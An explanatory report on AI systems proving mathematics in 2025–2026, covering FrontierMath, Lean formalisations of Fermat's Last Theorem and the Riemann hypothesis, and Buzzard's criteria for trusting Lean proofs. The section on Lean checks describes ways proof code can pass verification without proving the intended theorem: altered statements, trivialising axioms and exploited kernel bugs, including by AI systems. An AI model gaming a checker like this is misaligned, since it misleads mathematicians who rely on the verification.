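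A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong. The corrections therefore raised scores for all models but left their ranking broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores can still be compared fairly well between models on the same version, but not across versions. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that, in some of the first results on the new version, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The jump from 50% in March is due partly to better mathematics by the model and partly to a better answer key. A fair trend line would need the scores that Epoch AI has since recomputed for older models.

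In the data, a problem with a wrong official answer looks just like a problem that is too hard, so the errors corrected in the revision probably caused some of the apparent ceiling in autumn 2025. If every error had made its problem impossible to score on, no model could have got much above 58% on the old version, and the 57% of problems solved by October 2025 would have been almost everything available, though surely not all the errors were that serious. The errors also make it hard to say which model first passed 50% in the sense Buzzard intended. Claude Fable 5 was clearly past 50%. GPT-5.4 Pro only just reached it on the old version, and it or an earlier model might well have passed it if the official answers had been correct.

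By September OpenAI had reported a score of 97.6% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra, which fits 40 correct answers on the 41 problems that remain private and left little more to measure. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI's launch page had shown three different scores for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, first 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%. These correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41, so a difference of a few problems could now change how far ahead the leading model appeared to be. OpenAI attributed such changes in scores to noise and to differences in how the tests were run.

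### Open problems and Lean proofs

Epoch AI had begun work on a successor before this happened. In January 2026 it released a pilot of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of questions that mathematicians had seriously tried and failed to answer. There is no answer key to leak. Each problem comes with a program that checks proposed solutions, so the solution has to be an object that is hard to find but easy to test. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, supported the work. Epoch AI is the sole owner and sells access to the checking programs to anyone, though OpenAI has been the only buyer.

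According to a discussion at Understanding AI in the summer of 2026, three of the 50 open problems had been solved, mostly the less interesting ones. The format excludes most open problems in mathematics because, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*, they call for a proof of a general statement and have no object to check. A checking program also can't confirm that the object doesn't exist, and Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of FrontierMath's open problems have no solution of the required kind. In July 2026, Epoch removed two problems whose checking programs were too unreliable.

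Their own benchmark, launched on 1 September 2026, requires formal proofs, as Lean users had proposed for the original. Its problems come from Thomas Bloom's website, which catalogues the hundreds of problems posed by Paul Erdős. Bloom chose from the 652 then unsolved, picking the ones he considered most interesting and difficult, each worthy of a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. The chosen problems are stated in Lean as 68 conjectures. Three of these concern a single problem, the number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each possibility is a separate conjecture.

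A model has one attempt, $300 of computing and 72 hours to prove a conjecture or its negation. A separate program checks that the proof is valid and that the model has not altered the statement. In the first results, reported in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%, and four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five in all, which cost more than $220,000 in total.

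The drop from 97.6% to 3% reflects more than the difference between finding numbers and proving theorems. The Erdős problems are also much harder, since nobody had solved them, and writing a proof in Lean can cost more than discovering it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, the prose proof was 18 pages long and the Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because Mathlib lacked a deep theorem the proof relied on. The $300 limit matters too. By 29 October, people and AI systems working under any conditions had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI that month.

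## AI proofs from 2025 to 2026, and how Buzzard's view changed

Language models first reached gold-medal level at the IMO in July 2025. Over the next fifteen months, AI moved from school contests to research problems, and OpenAI released proofs in October 2026. In November, AI reached the Riemann hypothesis. Buzzard commented at most stages.

### The 2025 IMO and Putnam

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had solved five of that year's six IMO problems. Five full solutions earn 35 of 42 points, which was the minimum for a gold medal. The models wrote in prose and kept to the contestants' time limit, neither of which AlphaProof had done the year before. As recently as that spring, most of the models tested in *Proof or Bluff?* had failed badly on a similar contest.

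The IMO's own coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its model's. Buzzard complained about companies setting and marking their own work, but the IMO had set these problems, so his complaint applies best to OpenAI's marking. Both companies published their proofs, so anyone could mark them again, but outsiders couldn't check how much computing the models had used or whether either company had thrown away worse attempts. ByteDance and Harmonic produced proofs in Lean, which avoided most of the argument about marking.

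Neither language model solved Problem 6, which has a numerical answer. The task is to place rectangular tiles on a 2025 × 2025 grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. Leaving a diagonal uncovered takes 2n − 2 tiles on an n × n grid, and for n = 1, 2 and 3 this is the minimum. But for n = 4, a 2 × 2 tile in the middle and four 1 × 2 tiles around it in a pinwheel cover the grid as required with five tiles instead of six. The minimum for the full grid is 2,112, far below the 4,048 given by 2n − 2, so guessing from the first three cases would have failed too.

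In December 2025 AxiomProver, a system from the start-up Axiom, solved all twelve problems on that year's Putnam exam. In early 2026, in a post called "Accelerating mathematics", Buzzard still saw no decisive tool. The contest results were weak evidence against his view, because a contest problem has a known solution that a good student can find in a few hours.

### Unpublished research problems

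First Proof (2026), a non-profit testing project, gives AI systems unpublished research problems and has experts grade the proofs. OpenAI and Anthropic donate to it but don't choose the problems or grade the answers, which addresses most of Buzzard's complaint about the IMO.

The October 2026 batch had ten problems, in fields from topology to statistics, each with a known solution of at most 12 pages. Five systems each had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty reviewers then met for two days to grade the anonymised solutions for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work. Wrong answers lost points, so a system that could not solve a problem did better to submit nothing.

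The best entrant was ProofCouncil, software that calls OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra many times and checks its work. It solved nine of the ten problems, up from seven in the June batch. Astra on its own solved seven, two more than OpenAI's entry in June. Each batch had ten new problems, so a rise of two could be partly luck, but every October problem was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run and made major errors in every solution it submitted.

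These proofs are of the length and kind that mathematicians publish. But the problems were easier than open ones in an important way, because someone had already found a short proof of each.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

Buzzard had a five-year, £1 million grant to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In September 2026 he announced on his blog, in Xena's *FLT* (2026), that Anthropic had beaten him to it. (He had written off the company's first email as the work of a crank.)

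The theorem says that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed the proof in the 1990s. It is enough to treat n = 4, which is easy, and odd prime exponents p, because a solution for one exponent gives a solution for each of its factors. If aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution, one could write down the curve

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).

Wiles and Taylor proved that a large family of curves, including this one, correspond to highly symmetric functions called modular forms. Earlier work by Ken Ribet implied that this curve would have to correspond to a kind of modular form that does not exist, so there is no solution.

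Anthropic's version follows a 1995 account of this argument. One step in that account works only for primes from 17 up. The remaining odd primes, 3 to 13, belong to a class called the regular primes, for which another group had already formalised the theorem.

According to Anthropic, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal, though they occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Claude agents working in parallel did the rest in eleven days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. The agents had access to Mathlib, the published literature, the code from Buzzard's own project, and Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which others. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory behind Prove2Me, reports that earlier attempts without the platform failed because agents lost track of their work and duplicated it.

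Buzzard checked the result himself. The code runs to more than 13 million lines, and his own computer ran out of memory, so he told Anthropic he couldn't make any claims until he had seen it compile. The company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as all of Mathlib, and the proof checked out.

He thought mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" about Fermat's Last Theorem from the achievement, since he had already been 99.9% sure of the proof. But the speed impressed him. If an AI system could formalise thousands of pages of literature in eleven days, he expected that machines would soon formalise new research as it appeared. He expected them to find incomplete arguments and expose papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never written down. In 2024 he had worried about who would check the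 machines' proofs, but he now looked forward to machines checking everyone's proofs.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Formalising Fermat meant following a proof that people had already found. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, which Retraction Watch described as solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI wrote in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. People chose the problems but contributed very little to most of the proofs.

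About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, and none of those three had Lean code.

Ten days after the release, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems, both formally and informally". Less than a year earlier, Buzzard had seen no decisive tool. He and his co-authors now worried that people formalising everything as fast as possible could do lasting damage if they did it badly.

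### What a Lean check has to show

In 2024, Buzzard demanded both correctness and understanding, and Lean was supposed to ensure correctness. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), he explained why having Lean code is not enough, particularly if an AI system wrote it, and set out four questions to ask.

A Lean statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. Buzzard's example looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

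That mistake does limited harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. It is worse if the misstatement is true and easy. Suppose someone mixes up "for every n" and "for some n", and writes that for all positive a, b and c there is some n ≥ 3 with aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This takes two lines to prove. If n = 3 doesn't work, then a³ + b³ = c³, so c is larger than both a and b, and

c⁴ = c·a³ + c·b³ > a⁴ + b⁴,

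so n = 4 works. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it had checked Fermat's Last Theorem.

Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Buzzard found that around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. Those theorems may well be right, but Lean has not checked them. One paper, for example, claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said that the code for these papers proved the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression was that it had published before some of the formalisations were finished.

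A long statement is also hard to read. Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement alone requires about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is good evidence that no group is missing from the list, because an incomplete list would make the theorem false and the proof would fail. But if a faulty definition let in too many groups, the statement would be weaker than the real theorem, and a proof of it could still pass.

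Checking that the code for a large proof compiles may require a computer that few mathematicians own, as Buzzard found with Fermat's Last Theorem.

Code may not prove the statement it appears to prove, because it may contain a changed definition that is easy to miss or an added axiom that makes the theorem trivial. To guard against this, a checker writes the statement in a separate file that uses only trusted definitions. A program called Comparator then tests whether the theorem in the large library matches that statement.

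**Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?** This was a remote worry until 2026, when AI systems became very good at finding bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), links to two reports from August on faults in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs. It also announces a command that rechecks a proof with several independently written kernels. One of these kernels, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. Joachim Breitner (2026), who supervised Claude in writing con-leche, says in *Riemann con leche* that he had not seen an AI system exploit a Lean bug unless someone asked it to.

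Buzzard had no reason to think OpenAI's code would fail these tests, but for many of the papers, nobody had yet run all the tests.

Passing all four checks does not verify a prose proof published alongside the code. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The paper showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A reader who trusts the theorem because Lean checked it may therefore still be studying a faulty written argument.

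### The Riemann hypothesis

Eight days after Buzzard's post, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

The zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, extended to complex values of s. The Riemann hypothesis is that every s at which the function is zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part ½. Equivalently, the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x·log x. Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, the same claim for a family of related functions.

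He released it as 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean users went through Buzzard's four questions in about a day. The first was easy because Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement, and several kernels accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Claude wrote one of the kernels, con-leche, as well as the proof, so it helps that the official kernel and others by different programmers also accepted it.

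People contributed more to this proof than to most of OpenAI's. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge describes steering the work towards a combination of two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. The critic Gary Marcus stressed the months of expert guidance and argued that current AI could not have done it alone (*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, 2026). He may be right, but one success with guidance can't show what would have happened without it. Alpöge's account does suggest that Claude supplied major ideas as well as the routine work.

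On the same day Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it that they found with the help of AI models. In early 2025 models had been hopeless at marking even their own olympiad solutions.

### Proofs that teach people little

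AI proofs have done much worse on Buzzard's second demand. First Proof's reviewers judged that only four of Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. They found the writing generally weak, and even ProofCouncil had negative average scores on a third of its responses. OpenAI promised better exposition and citations in future releases.

There is hardly any exposition to criticise for the Riemann hypothesis. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years. In 2024 Alex Meiburg had valued a proof for what people would learn by studying it, and most of that study remains to be done.

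Buzzard had acknowledged the problem on 1 October, in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026). He wrote that the deepest AI proofs often came with a poor write-up or none, and gave little clue to where the ideas came from. He was still "extremely excited about the future of our field" and said he woke up every morning feeling that way. Many of his colleagues were upset. He sorted their reactions into the first four of the five stages of grief in Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's model, and added that some of them would deny they were grieving.

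Some mathematicians had joined the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members commit to not publishing AI-generated work. One member, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, said he would never use AI and would "die on that hill". Others were angry. An advisory group of senior mathematicians asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, and to help pay for people to understand the results. A postdoc was thinking of leaving research. A PhD student who had been stuck on a lemma watched ChatGPT prove it on its first attempt, and wondered what the point was.

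Scholze's objection is the closest to Buzzard's own demand. His example was elliptic curves, whose rank measures how plentiful their rational solutions are. Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun's curve of rank 29 had a geometric explanation. The newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came only with equations, and Scholze said, "We didn't *learn* anything really".

People on social media accused mathematicians of moving the goalposts by emphasizing understanding only after machines could prove hard theorems. Buzzard thought this unfair, because experts had long known that prize-winning results bring new understanding as well as a new theorem. He could have cited his own 2024 post, in which he emphasized understanding when AI could not yet prove such theorems.

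The benefits he had listed in September, such as less painful refereeing and fewer hidden gaps in the literature, are mostly about correctness, so they would not satisfy Scholze. But Buzzard's Fermat project still includes a document in which people can explore the modern proof. He guessed that Anthropic would never write such a document, because the company would feel its job was done.

On 21 November Buzzard introduced a guest post by the mathematician Mitchell Taylor. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers in Lean. Buzzard wrote that if someone had shown him the post in 2024 and told him this was what life would be like in 2026, he suspected he would not have believed it.
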